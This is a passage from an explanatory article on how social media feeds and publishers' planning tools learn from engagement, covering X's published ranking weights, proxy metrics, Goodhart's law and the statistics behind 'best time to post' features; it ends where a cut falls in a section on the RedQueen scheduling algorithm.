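# Learning from engagement in social media: how feeds and planning tools optimise for what resonates, and what human oversight can do

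## Why engagement stands in for quality

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X shows users when they open its app. The order matters because few people reach the end. Instagram reported that users in 2016 missed 70% of the posts in their feeds (cited in Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A chronological feed, the simplest kind, puts the newest posts first and usually shows only posts from accounts the user follows. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016 to ranking posts by how they predict each user will react, and Reddit did so in 2021. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms now rank mainly this way. The paper summarises a day of discussion among 18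 people, including staff from seven platforms.

An engagement signal is a recorded reaction to a post, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share, or the time a user spent viewing it, which requires no deliberate act. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description of one of Facebook's ranking systems, lists among the system's inputs the seconds a user spent on each post, by topic, and the likes the user gave to a topic in the last 30 days. Software that uses such records to select and order posts is called a recommender system, or recommender. A recommender does engagement-based ranking when it orders posts by the reactions a model predicts they will get from a given user.

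Publishers use planning tools that schedule an account's posts, record their results and suggest timing, format or text for the next ones. An early related tool was Blossom, a bot that the New York Times built inside the messaging app Slack. It predicted which articles would do well on social media and suggested them to editors, who put only about 50 stories a day on the paper's main Facebook page (Nieman Lab, *The New York Times built a Slack bot*, 2015). Current products vary in how much they do. Sprout Social's *Optimal Send Times Model Card* describes a tool that recommends only when to post, based on 16 weeks of an account's past engagement. Birdeye's *Introducing the Social AI Posts Planner* advertises one that also drafts the posts, using performance data.

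Recommenders and planning tools both optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A newspaper may want its readers to understand a council budget, and a platform wants income and users who come back. The record of a single post includes clicks, but not whether either goal was met.

### Two learning loops

Suppose a regional newspaper posts a report on high lead levels in a housing estate's tap water and, the same afternoon, a clip of firefighters lifting a dog out of a storm drain. A reader glances at the water report but watches the clip twice and shares it.

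The platform records all of this. Narayanan explains in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most recommenders try to estimate how people like this user reacted to posts like this one. The share therefore raises the predicted score of other rescue clips, for this user and for people with similar histories. The platform shows them more such clips, records what they do and adjusts its predictions again. In *Facebook Video AI system*, Meta says that its system gathers candidate videos partly from what the user recently watched and orders them by how likely the user is to engage with them.

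The newspaper's planning tool runs another loop, through which the publisher learns which posts to make. By the next morning, the tool has recorded 900 shares for the clip and 12 for the water report. It suggests a similar clip for the same hour, an editor approves it, and the tool uses the result to make its next suggestion.

Those 900 shares are a poor measure of what the newspaper's readers prefer, because they also reflect how widely the recommender showed the clip. Once the first viewers reacted well, it showed the clip to more people, some of whom shared it too. Narayanan suggests that if one post is 10% more engaging than another, this compounding might give it a hundred times the reach. His numbers are meant to illustrate how a small difference in appeal can become an enormous difference in the results that reach the planning tool. Dividing each post's shares by the number of people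 who saw it gives an engagement rate, which removes only part of the distortion, because the recommender also showed the posts to people who were likely to react.

The next rescue clip then joins the posts the recommender selects from. If other newspapers' tools make the same suggestion, readers will see more clips and fewer water reports, and the platform's records will seem to show a growing demand for clips. Both loops can run without anyone asking whether the people on the estate know about the lead.

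### Why platforms use it anyway

A platform's managers may want advertising income, contented users and perhaps a healthy public debate, but these goals don't determine whether a particular user should see the post about the dog or the one about the water first. Narayanan argues that there is no good way to trace such a small decision to its long-term effect, whereas every post in the feed produces immediate feedback about whether and how the user engaged with it.

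The feedback is also plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, assuming the videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them. In a 2016 passage he quotes, YouTube researchers said they trained their model on completed watches, although the site also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, because the watch history was orders of magnitude larger. Meta (2022) similarly said that likes and other interactions generate billions of training examples, far more than its "Show More/Show Less" buttons, which let people say directly what they want. Reactions are also very easy to collect, since people produce them by using the app.

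Engagement also brings in advertising revenue, which made up $59.4 billion, or about 98%, of the $60.8 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for the second quarter of 2026. Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier to 3% more daily users, so the average user saw roughly a tenth more ads. Longer visits or more closely spaced ads could explain the increase, and the published totals are not detailed enough to separate the two. Either way, a user who stays and returns is worth more to the company than one who reads a single useful post and leaves.

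Engagement measures more than commercial value. Several platforms have kept groups of users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. On Twitter they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Returning to a service is an active choice, so it is a better sign than a stray click that people get something from it. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds in these experiments also used many other signals, such as scores for content quality. Workshop participants also generally found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, mattered more for whether users stayed than light reactions did.

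### What people do and what they say they want

Engagement-based ranking relies on the economic concept of revealed preference, which is what a person appears to want, judging by what they do, such as clicking. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to describe how ranking systems treat a reaction to a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

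The inference can fail even when the platform means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. In the paper's model, each person has an impulsive side, which takes the next item, and a reflective side, which has a view about how much is enough. The paper counts the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. That is a philosophical choice as much as a psychological finding, and a reader who thinks people are entitled to act on impulse can reject it. In the party example, refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. So more engagement can mean a happier or an unhappier user depending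 on the content, and the platform cannot tell which from the number of items consumed.

Platforms see the mismatch in their own data. When Meta described Facebook's "Show More/Show Less" buttons, it noted that some users like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. Meta also asked randomly chosen users of Reels, Facebook's short-video service, how well a video matched their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests were right about 48.3% of the videos they marked as matches, and found only 45.4% of the videos that did match. These figures describe one set of rules, and the full ranking system may do better or worse.

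Asking people is an imperfect remedy. Answers change with the wording. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, and a question such as whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar. Platforms don't survey most users about most posts, so they train models to predict the missing answers. One platform reported a weak correlation, typically about 0.2, between predicted and actual answers.

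A user's deliberate choices can also be hard to detect from behaviour. If a feed is full of angry posts, the recommender may be promoting them, or the user may have chosen to follow angry people. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one from followed accounts controls for whom the user follows, but the user might still prefer the angrier posts from those accounts. The researchers therefore also asked users about each post.

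### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for the measure. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the video. A click is a reasonable sign of interest as long as nobody is designing for it, but under this ranking misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread across the site, and YouTube moved to predicted watch time, as Narayanan recounts in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

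In that case uploaders adapted to the measure. Engagement can also diverge from quality without any such adaptation, because a recommender searches an enormous stock for the items with the highest predicted reactions, and some of those will be items that people click for reasons unrelated to quality. Narayanan's example is the online ad showing earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any ad that a handful of clicks out of morbid curiosity counts as success, and the calculation omits the people who recoil and leave the page. The size of the gap depends on the signal, the content and the strength of the optimisation. Goodhart's law by itself gives no reason to assume that a particular feed has gone wrong.

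### Four meanings of "good"

Disputes about feeds often conflate several ways a post can be good. It can offer what the user values on reflection, which researchers measure by asking about individual posts or the whole experience. It can be accurate, which fact-checkers, paid raters or models trained on their judgements have to assess. It can benefit society, for example by reducing affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. It can also achieve the publisher's purpose, such as gaining a subscriber, getting someone vaccinated or stopping a resident from drinking unsafe water, and only the publisher can say what counts as success.

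A post can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. The dog clip may be accurate and harmless, and leave viewers glad they watched it, but still do nothing for a newspaper that wanted to warn the estate that week. Narayanan observes that people who consume election misinformation may love it, in which case a feed judged by surveys of their satisfaction would score well for serving it. He also argues that institutions such as science and journalism have standards of quality that recommenders ignore, and that these institutions grow weaker as they come to depend on feeds to distribute their work. His argument concerns a long process that is best documented in news and that nobody has measured across institutions.

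In industry usage, a "quality" score can cover informativeness, toxicity, nudity or spam. Many of the participants whose experience Cunningham and colleagues collected had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality by such measures, and some had found the pattern stronger for political and health content. Cunningham and colleagues warn that ranking can exaggerate this pattern. Where a feed ranks on both engagement and quality, a post that scores low on one must score high on the other to be shown, so the two will look negatively related among the posts users see even if they are unrelated across all posts. The participants still thought they had enough evidence that the negative relationship is real, though much of that evidence is held inside the companies.

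### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Published ranking code shows which reactions a platform predicts and how it combines them into a score, but not whether users were glad of the result. Formal models show what must follow from their stated assumptions, so their relevance depends on how realistic those assumptions are. Company records describe experiments far larger than outsiders could run, but the public sees only what the company chose to publish or an employee chose to leak.

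Audits can isolate the effect of ranking on content by comparing what a ranked feed and a chronological feed would show the same person. Experiments on live feeds randomly assign people to different rankings to measure effects on behaviour and attitudes. These experiments are poor at detecting harm to society. If a ranking system damages public debate, the damage also reaches the comparison group, so the difference between the groups may stay near zero. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading null results as proof that platforms have no broad effects, and note that experiments on individual viewers miss changes in what publishers produce.

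Researchers can reward a language model, a system that generates text, for writing what an audience prefers, and then examine how its writing changes. These laboratory experiments give a little evidence of how publishers might adapt to engagement, though the setting is much simpler than a newsroom. Tests of alternative rankings come closest to showing whether a feed could do better. But when only some users receive the new ranking, publishers still write for the old one, so the tests don't show how publishers would adapt to the new one.

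## How a feed turns reactions into a ranking: evidence from published code

X has published more of its ranking system than other social networks have, so its code shows most clearly how recorded reactions affect a post's position in a feed. Twitter released part of its code in March 2023. X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes a promise by Elon Musk, the company's owner, to publish the code again every four weeks. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that the January release lacked the ranking weights, the numbers that multiply each predicted reaction in a post's score. X added them on 13 August 2026. Its stated aim, quoted in Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), was to let people work out for themselves whether X limits their reach and whether the system is fair.

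The code runs the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers.

### Finding candidates

When a user opens the feed, X first gathers posts that might belong in it. X (2026) describes two main sources in the documentation of its May release. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. It turns the user's past reactions into a list of numbers, turns each post into another list of the same length, and picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. It measures the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A user who has shared many rescue clips ends up with numbers close to those of other rescue clips, even though no one at X defined that category.

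JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, reports a pool of a few thousand candidates per request. Scoring selects 50 of these, and 35 are shown. The other 15 replace any that later safety checks remove.

Before scoring, X discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. It also discards old posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the limit as 48 hours, while JOPR found different limits for different sources. If a resident doesn't follow the regional newspaper and has never reacted to council news, Phoenix may not even retrieve the report about lead in the tap water, in which case the ranking weights make no difference to whether that resident sees it.

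### Predicting each reaction

Phoenix then estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of many ways. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. It takes in the user's past reactions and a candidate post, and produces separate probabilities for reactions such as a like, reply, repost, click or follow, and for the reactions X would rather avoid ("not interested", mute, block and report). JOPR counts about sixty predictions, a few of which are quantities rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds the user will spend viewing the post.

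Phoenix scores each post independently of the others in its batch. This lets X store a pool of scored candidates for three minutes and reuse it if the user refreshes, which is why a refreshed feed can look much like the one before.

According to heise online, the 2023 system used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image and how many followers its author had. X now says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb. That fairly describes how the new model makes predictions, but not the whole ranking, because people at X still choose the numbers that turn those predictions into an order.

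### How reactions become training data

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit recorded outcomes. Each time X shows someone a post, it can record the user's earlier activity, the post, and the reactions that followed as a training example. If the model predicted a 5% chance of a like, training raises that estimate for similar users and posts when the user liked the post, and lowers it when the user scrolled past. After many examples, when a well-trained model predicts a 5% chance, about one viewer in twenty will like the post.

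A single reaction therefore affects the feed in two ways. It joins the user's own history, which Phoenix uses the next time it builds their feed. Later it can become a training example, which changes predictions for other people as well. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction lowers a post's ranking mainly for people who behave like the person who gave it, and only if the post had appeared in that person's home feed. A group that opens a post from a link in a private chat and reports it together should have much less effect on its ranking. JOPR adds that mass reports might still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

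Only posts that somebody has seen can produce training examples. If the model underrates a post and X doesn't show it, there are no reactions to correct the estimate. X partly allows for this. Under the August settings, it can move one post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen the post. The small audience there provides the missing evidence, though this still consists of likes, clicks and other reactions.

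In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, a Knight First Amendment Institute article about the 2023 code, Narayanan argued that the data matter much more than the code. Two algorithms trained on the same records generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records, because the records contain the patterns in users' behaviour. X's August release includes Phoenix's training code, but with synthetic data, so outsiders can run the training but not find out what the real model has learned.

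### The weighted sum

X then combines the predictions into a single score:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … 

Each probability is the model's estimate of how likely this user is to react to this post in a particular way, and each weight is a number that X has set for that reaction. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating probabilities, a forecasting task that the model can do well or badly, from setting weights, which is the platform's judgement about how much each reaction is worth.

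Antipov's report and JOPR's walk-through give the same August values. The December values come from outside readings of the code X released at the start of that month. Fewer people have checked these readings, and X may change the values in any update.

| Predicted reaction | Weight, 13 August 2026 | Weight, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
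| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August, a repost also had a weight of 1, and a reply or a quotation had a weight of 5. The December values add a further 0.385 for a click after which the user stays at least 10 seconds.

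X's formula multiplies each reaction's weight by the chance that a particular viewer will react that way. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received. Soon after the August release, people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them, and put the average chance of a report at less than a thousandth of the chance of a like. If a post has a 3% chance of a like, a typical chance of a report is then below 0.003%. At the August weights, the like adds 0.015 to the score and the report subtracts less than about 0.007.

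The weights reflect what X wants more or less of, but they also scale up rare reactions that would otherwise add almost nothing to the sum, so it is risky to read the table as a list of the company's values. A 1-in-2,000 chance that a viewer copies a post's link adds 0.01, about half of what a 3% chance of a like adds at the December weight. Social Media Today nonetheless concluded from the figure for copied links that the best way to reach more people on X is to make posts they will pass on.

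Viewing time had a weight of only 0.004 in August, but X applies that weight to every predicted second. At face value, ten seconds of predicted viewing added 0.04 to the score, more than a 5% chance of a like added at the time. JOPR warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions, which the weights don't show.

### Two invented posts

Suppose two accounts post about the lead in the estate's water. Post A says the tests found something shocking but gives the finding only to people who open the post. Post B gives the lead level, the affected streets and the advice to use bottled water in its first two lines. Phoenix makes the predictions below for one resident. The numbers are invented, but the weights are the December ones. The example assumes that every other prediction is equal for the two posts and that anyone who opens a post stays for 10 seconds.

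| Predicted reaction | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.06 | 0.042 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Click and stay 10 seconds | 0.385 | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.0005 | −0.028 | 0.0002 | −0.011 |
| Score | | | 0.125 | | 0.064 |

Post A scores almost twice as high as post B, although the resident is twice as likely to like B. The difference comes from clicks. Readers have little reason to open B because the post already gives them the information, which makes it useful but lowers its score.

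The order is sensitive to small changes in the negative predictions. If the predicted chance that the resident taps "not interested" on post A rises from 0.0005 to 0.002, A's score falls to about 0.042 and B moves ahead. This correction works only to the extent that people recognise what they dislike and object to it. A resident who enjoyed the teaser, or who felt mildly cheated and scrolled on, gives no negative feedback.

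Neither sum has a term for whether the lead level is correct or whether the resident stops drinking the water. Accuracy can affect the score if it changes how people react, and X has separate labels for some kinds of harmful content. But if the shocking finding in A were false and the predicted reactions stayed the same, A would still score 0.125.

### Adjustments after the sum

X next adjusts the scores for reasons that have little to do with the individual post. To stop one busy account from filling the feed, it multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, the fourth by about 0.34, and later posts by values that approach 0.25. It also cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 25%, and JOPR found that the same reduction applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A further step reorders the highest-ranked posts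 to keep similar ones apart.

These rules can change the order of posts with similar scores. If post A were its author's third post in the feed, its score would fall from 0.125 to 0.055, below post B's. If it were the author's second post and the resident didn't follow the author, its score would fall to 0.059, also below B's. Both comparisons assume that the resident follows B's author and that B's score isn't reduced.

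X then applies a separate set of rules to decide whether to show a post, put it behind a warning or remove it. The standard depends on whether the user follows the author, and JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Some use spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch more innocent posts. X accepts that error for a recommendation from a stranger but not for an account the user chose to follow, so a post can reach its author's followers and nobody else. Finally, X inserts the advertisements, and it may reorder the ranked posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable content.

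### The choices people made

The clearest evidence of human choice is that X keeps changing the weights while the formula stays the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged. Relative to a like, X has relaxed the penalties for "not interested" and for reports. In August, "not interested" counted 86 times as much against a post as a like counted for it, and by December this had fallen to 79 times. The ratio for a report fell from 468 to about 330. The weight on "not interested" itself grew from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, two steps of exactly 10%, and then by smaller steps to −55.72, but the weight on a like rose faster. X has also roughly halved the value of a bare click relative to a like.

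Social Media Today listed the weights from 2023. A like counted 0.5, the same as in August 2026, but a reply counted 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then responded to counted 75. A click that led the user to stay in the conversation for two minutes counted 10. *X just open sourced its algorithm* puts the weight on a report at roughly −369, citing a leaked file. The weight of a plain reply fell from 27 times that of a like in 2023 to 10 times in the August 2026 release.

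X has kept a large reward for replies between users who follow each other, which JOPR calls a bet on conversation. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight for these users' original posts, raising it to 20. The bonus applies only to the predicted reply, so a post gains little from it unless the model predicts that the user is likely to reply.

A strong reward for replies encourages people to solicit them, for example by ending a post with an unnecessary question. In November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, which a Grok-based spam check assigns. According to X's description of the reply label, the ranking ignores predicted replies for any post that carries it. The effect could be large, because at a weight of 5, a 2% chance of a reply adds 0.10, nearly as much as post A's whole score in the example above. Since the early December release, the code has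 looked up these labels for the 200 leading candidates in each feed. The public code doesn't include the final step, which would leave replies out of the score. The labels are probably in use, since X fetches them, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

X also intends to rely more on reading time. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Musk outlined new models that would better predict how long users view a post and which posts they read to the end. X didn't say when it would introduce them or how much weight they would have relative to existing signals. Reading time is still an engagement signal, and in 2023 Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of such passive measures from Twitter's formula because they reward posts that people can't help staring at.

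Adding the weighted reactions together is also a design choice, and it lets enough of one reaction make up for a shortfall in another. Li and Gao argue that this favours posts that draw quick reactions, such as likes and reposts, over posts that draw replies and quotations, which take more thought. They rebuilt a simplified version of the 2023 ranker and fed it posts from the 2024 United States election, labelled by the reliability of the websites they linked to. In their simulation, halving the weight on replies did not reduce the exposure of posts linking to unreliable sites relative to other posts, but holding each post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did reduce it.

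The result is a modest reason to look beyond the weights, since it comes from a simulation and only about 2% of the posts were labelled. The paper's title also suggests more than its data show. In the labelled sample, posts linking to unreliable sites received on average about a third as many views as posts linking to reliable ones, and they had an advantage only compared with what a different formula would give them. X also needs a label against posts that fish for replies, which casts doubt on the premise that replies are thoughtful.

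### What other platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. The largest platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, note that the Act doesn't mention source code, although regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and approved researchers can request internal data.

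A plain-language explanation can omit what matters most for ranking, even if it satisfies a curious user. Outsiders can learn from Meta's system descriptions and the papers by YouTube's engineers that viewing time counts, but they would need the weights to work out how much viewing time makes up for a missing comment. Facebook's past weights became public through leaked documents. Narayanan said Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula when it did so in 2023. In January 2026, before the current weights appeared, heise online judged that X had already disclosed more than other networks.

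Disclosure may be getting harder. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the company is working on merging large language models with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. When such a model labels a post as spam, the label depends on the model's training and instructions, which a list of main parameters does not include.

### What the code leaves out

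X's release has large gaps too. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists omissions including the trained values of Phoenix, the instructions X gives to its content-labelling models, and the method for assembling a user's history of reactions. X has also blanked out several of the thresholds at which a safety label takes effect. Without the trained values, outsiders can't calculate the probabilities that go into the formula, so they can't work out why a particular resident saw post A. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the training records are private and publishing a spam threshold would help spammers stay just below it.

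Bekavac and Mayer tested how far an outsider could trace the feed's decisions through X's older repository, first released in 2023 and updated in 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. At 13 points they could go no further because they reached something X hadn't published. For instance, all 30 ranking weights in that version were zero because X set the real values elsewhere. The August 2026 release included the real weights for the newer system.

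Their audit also found code that is no longer used. The first 2023 releases multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 the multipliers had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. Subscription status had become one of many inputs to the ranking model, and its effect can't be determined from the code. A careless reader could have reported the old multipliers as current. Readers could also miss code that is in use, because outsiders can't verify that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

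A setting in the public code may also differ from what a given user gets, because X tests variations on groups of users. Antipov notes that some of the August settings for promoting new authors depend on such groups. The release leaves out the results of these experiments, which would show what happened when X raised a weight.

Even complete code wouldn't show how a feed affects people, which is why researchers run experiments on live feeds. It also wouldn't show how far a post travels. Narayanan pointed out that, because early reactions compound, multiplying the scores of subscribers' posts by two to four could increase their reach by less than a factor of two or by more than a factor of four.

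## How planning tools learn from scheduled posts and their results

A publisher sees only the outcome of a platform's ranking. It knows what it posted and when, and the platform later reports how many people saw each post and how they reacted. Planning tools learn from these records, which are short for most accounts.

*How We Calculate Best Times to Post* (Winternheimer, 2025) includes the query that Buffer, a maker of planning tools, runs on its customers' Instagram posts. For each post, the query retrieves the time, the type, the numbers of likes, comments, shares and saves, the reach (how many people saw the post) and the impressions (how many times it appeared on a screen). Winternheimer defines the engagement rate as interactions divided by impressions, but the published code divides by reach. If ten people each see a post twice and one of them likes it, the rate is 10% by reach and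 5% by impressions, so rates from different tools may not be comparable.

A planning tool records a post's topic only if a person or a model labels it. Sprout Social's *What AI and automation features are available in Sprout and Influencer Marketing?* lists the data each of the company's features uses. The timing features use only timestamps and summaries of past interactions, so they recommend an hour without any information about what the posts said. No tool has a record of how the same post would have done at another hour, which a publisher needs to know when choosing a time.

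### Averages by time slot

The simplest method is to group past posts by when they appeared, average the results in each group, and recommend the posting time with the highest average. Agorapulse's *Facebook Content metrics* describes a tool that shows these averages as a heatmap, a coloured grid of reach and engagement by day and hour.

Other makers say less about their calculations. The table compares the help and product pages of Hootsuite (*See the absolute best time to post on social media*), Sprout Social, Buffer and Social News Desk (*SND's AI helps you pick the best time to post*), which sells to newsrooms. The Buffer row describes an Instagram feature of Buffer's older analytics tool, which the company has since replaced.

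| Tool | Evidence it uses | If there is too little evidence | What the maker doesn't disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hootsuite | The last 30 days of impressions, engagement rate, link clicks and comments, and the hours when followers are online | The industry standard for each network | How it combines these measures |
| Sprout Social | 16 weeks of engagement, with the day and time | Times based on similar data for the network and time zone | How it turns the data into a score for every five minutes of the week |
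| Buffer | The last 100 posts and followers' online activity | Buffer's general research on Instagram | The formula for predicted reach |
| Social News Desk | The account's past posts and their engagement | Not stated | The model, the time window and any tests |

The choice of measure can change the recommended hour. Hootsuite (2021) introduced suggestions that differ depending on whether a customer wants awareness, engagement or website traffic. Sprout Social's *Optimal Send Times* counts private messages as engagement, so a burst of complaints could apparently raise an hour's score.

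Sprout and Buffer look at when followers react to an account's posts, so their results depend on when the account has already posted. Buffer acknowledges that an account that posts only on Mondays at 8 a.m. will probably get Monday at around 8 a.m. as its best time, and it advises customers to try other days and hours for a while. Metricool's *Planner Features* describes a way to avoid this problem on X, where the tool uses the hours at which an account's followers published their own posts in the past week. This shows when the followers are active, but not whether they want to read the account's posts.

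### How chance produces a best time

Suppose a food bank has published 40 posts, eight in each of five weekly time slots, and that timing makes no difference to engagement. The true engagement rate (reactions divided by people reached) is 3% in every slot, and individual posts vary around it with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2 percentage points.

An average of eight posts varies less than a single post does. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an average and the true rate, is

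2 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

The tool then picks the highest of five such averages. If they vary independently and follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.16 standard errors, or about 0.8 points, above the true rate. The charity can therefore expect its best slot to show a rate of about 3.8% and its worst about 2.2%. On its dashboard, the best time would outperform the worst by about 75%, and a staff member might well rearrange the working week to post at that time.

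Waiting for more data helps, but very slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of half a point between two slots, at the usual 5% significance level, the charity would need about 250 posts in each. At 40 posts every 16 weeks, that would take almost four years, even if it posted only in those two slots. Sprout divides the week much more finely than the charity's five slots, into 2,016 five-minute periods. For a small account, most of these would contain no reactions, so Sprout presumably smooths the data.

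A tool's maker could test its recommendations on posts it didn't use to make them. In the charity's case, the next eight posts in the winning slot would average about 3% again. Sprout says it has no separate evaluation dataset in the traditional sense, and that it measures effectiveness "ad hoc" by whether engagement increases when customers use the suggested times.

### Borrowing data from other accounts

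Pooling many accounts reduces the role of chance. Winternheimer's analysis covers about 3.1 million posts from 106,000 Instagram profiles. The raw rates vary wildly, with a maximum above 145,000%, so Winternheimer compares each post with its own account's record:

z = (the post's rate − the account's average rate) ÷ the account's standard deviation.

A score of 1 means the post did one standard deviation better than the account's average. Winternheimer then takes the median score for each hour of the week. The ten best hours all fall on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, with scores from −0.152 to −0.164. The scores are negative because a few very successful posts pull each account's average above its typical post. The gap between the first hour and the tenth is 0.012 standard deviations. For the charity, that would be the difference between a rate of 3.00% and about 3.02%.

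The published list leaves out the worst hours, so it doesn't show what an account might lose by posting at 3 a.m. An engagement rate also doesn't reflect one of the main benefits of good timing, which is that more followers see the post. If twice as many see it and twice as many react, the rate stays the same.

Studies that count reactions report larger effects. In *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages*, Kumar, Ande and colleagues (2019) derived posting schedules from 300,000 posts on Facebook pages and concluded that the best schedule could bring seven times the average number of reactions. Their figure comes from past posts, so it may partly reflect what the pages published at the hours that drew the most reactions.

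Pooled schedules also ignore differences between audiences. A London School of Economics blog article (LSE, 2015) reported that schedules based on a whole city or network were less effective than personalised ones. A small account therefore has to choose between general advice that may not suit its followers and personalised advice that may be mostly noise. Buffer's *Your Social Data Should Work for You* (2026) introduces a feature that suggests posting times based on patterns across each network, but doesn't disclose the algorithm.

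### Topic and timing

More data doesn't help if a publisher posts different kinds of content at different times. Suppose the charity's stories about volunteers have a true engagement rate of 4% and its appeals for money a rate of 2%, whatever the hour. Seven of its eight Friday evening posts are stories, and seven of its eight Monday morning posts are appeals. Friday's average will be about 3.75% and Monday's about 2.25%. The tool will recommend Fridays, but moving the appeals to Friday won't raise their engagement. This is an example of confounding, because a difference caused by topic looks like an effect of timing.

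The Keller Center's *Timing is Everything* compared link clicks at different times of day for 5,706 Facebook posts from one of the top 50 American newspapers. That many posts should average out most of the luck. But if the newspaper ran crime reports in the morning and recipes at night, the comparison would still mix the effect of timing with the effect of topic.

Regression on post features tries to separate them. It estimates how much each recorded feature adds to the result while holding the others fixed:

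predicted rate = base + a × (story) + b × (Friday evening) + c × (video) + …

Each feature in brackets is 1 if the post has it and 0 if it doesn't. With enough stories on Mondays and appeals on Fridays, the regression would estimate a at about 2 points and b at about zero, but the charity has only one of each. If the tool has no record of topic, it can't make the correction at all.

In *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026) tried a more flexible version, built from decision trees, on 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands. They counted each reaction as 1, each comment as 5 and each share as 10, and predicted the logarithm of the total. Their best model explained 82% of the variation between posts. The brand alone explained 69%, and since the totals aren't divided by audience size, much of that probably reflects how many followers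 each brand has. Seven timing features, including the age of the post and how often the brand posted, made up 2.9% of the model's total feature importance, a measure of how much its accuracy depends on each feature.

The hashtag results are hard to turn into advice. Posts with more hashtags tended to do better, but posts with more hashtags than the brand usually used tended to do worse. Singh and colleagues warn that these are associations, not established causes, and suggest that managers test the recommendations before relying on them.

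### RedQueen

Zarezade, Upadhyay and colleagues (2016) argued that an account's influence, content and wording all confound likes and shares. They therefore left these reactions out of their algorithm, *RedQueen*, and designed it to keep the account's latest post near the top of its followers' feeds.

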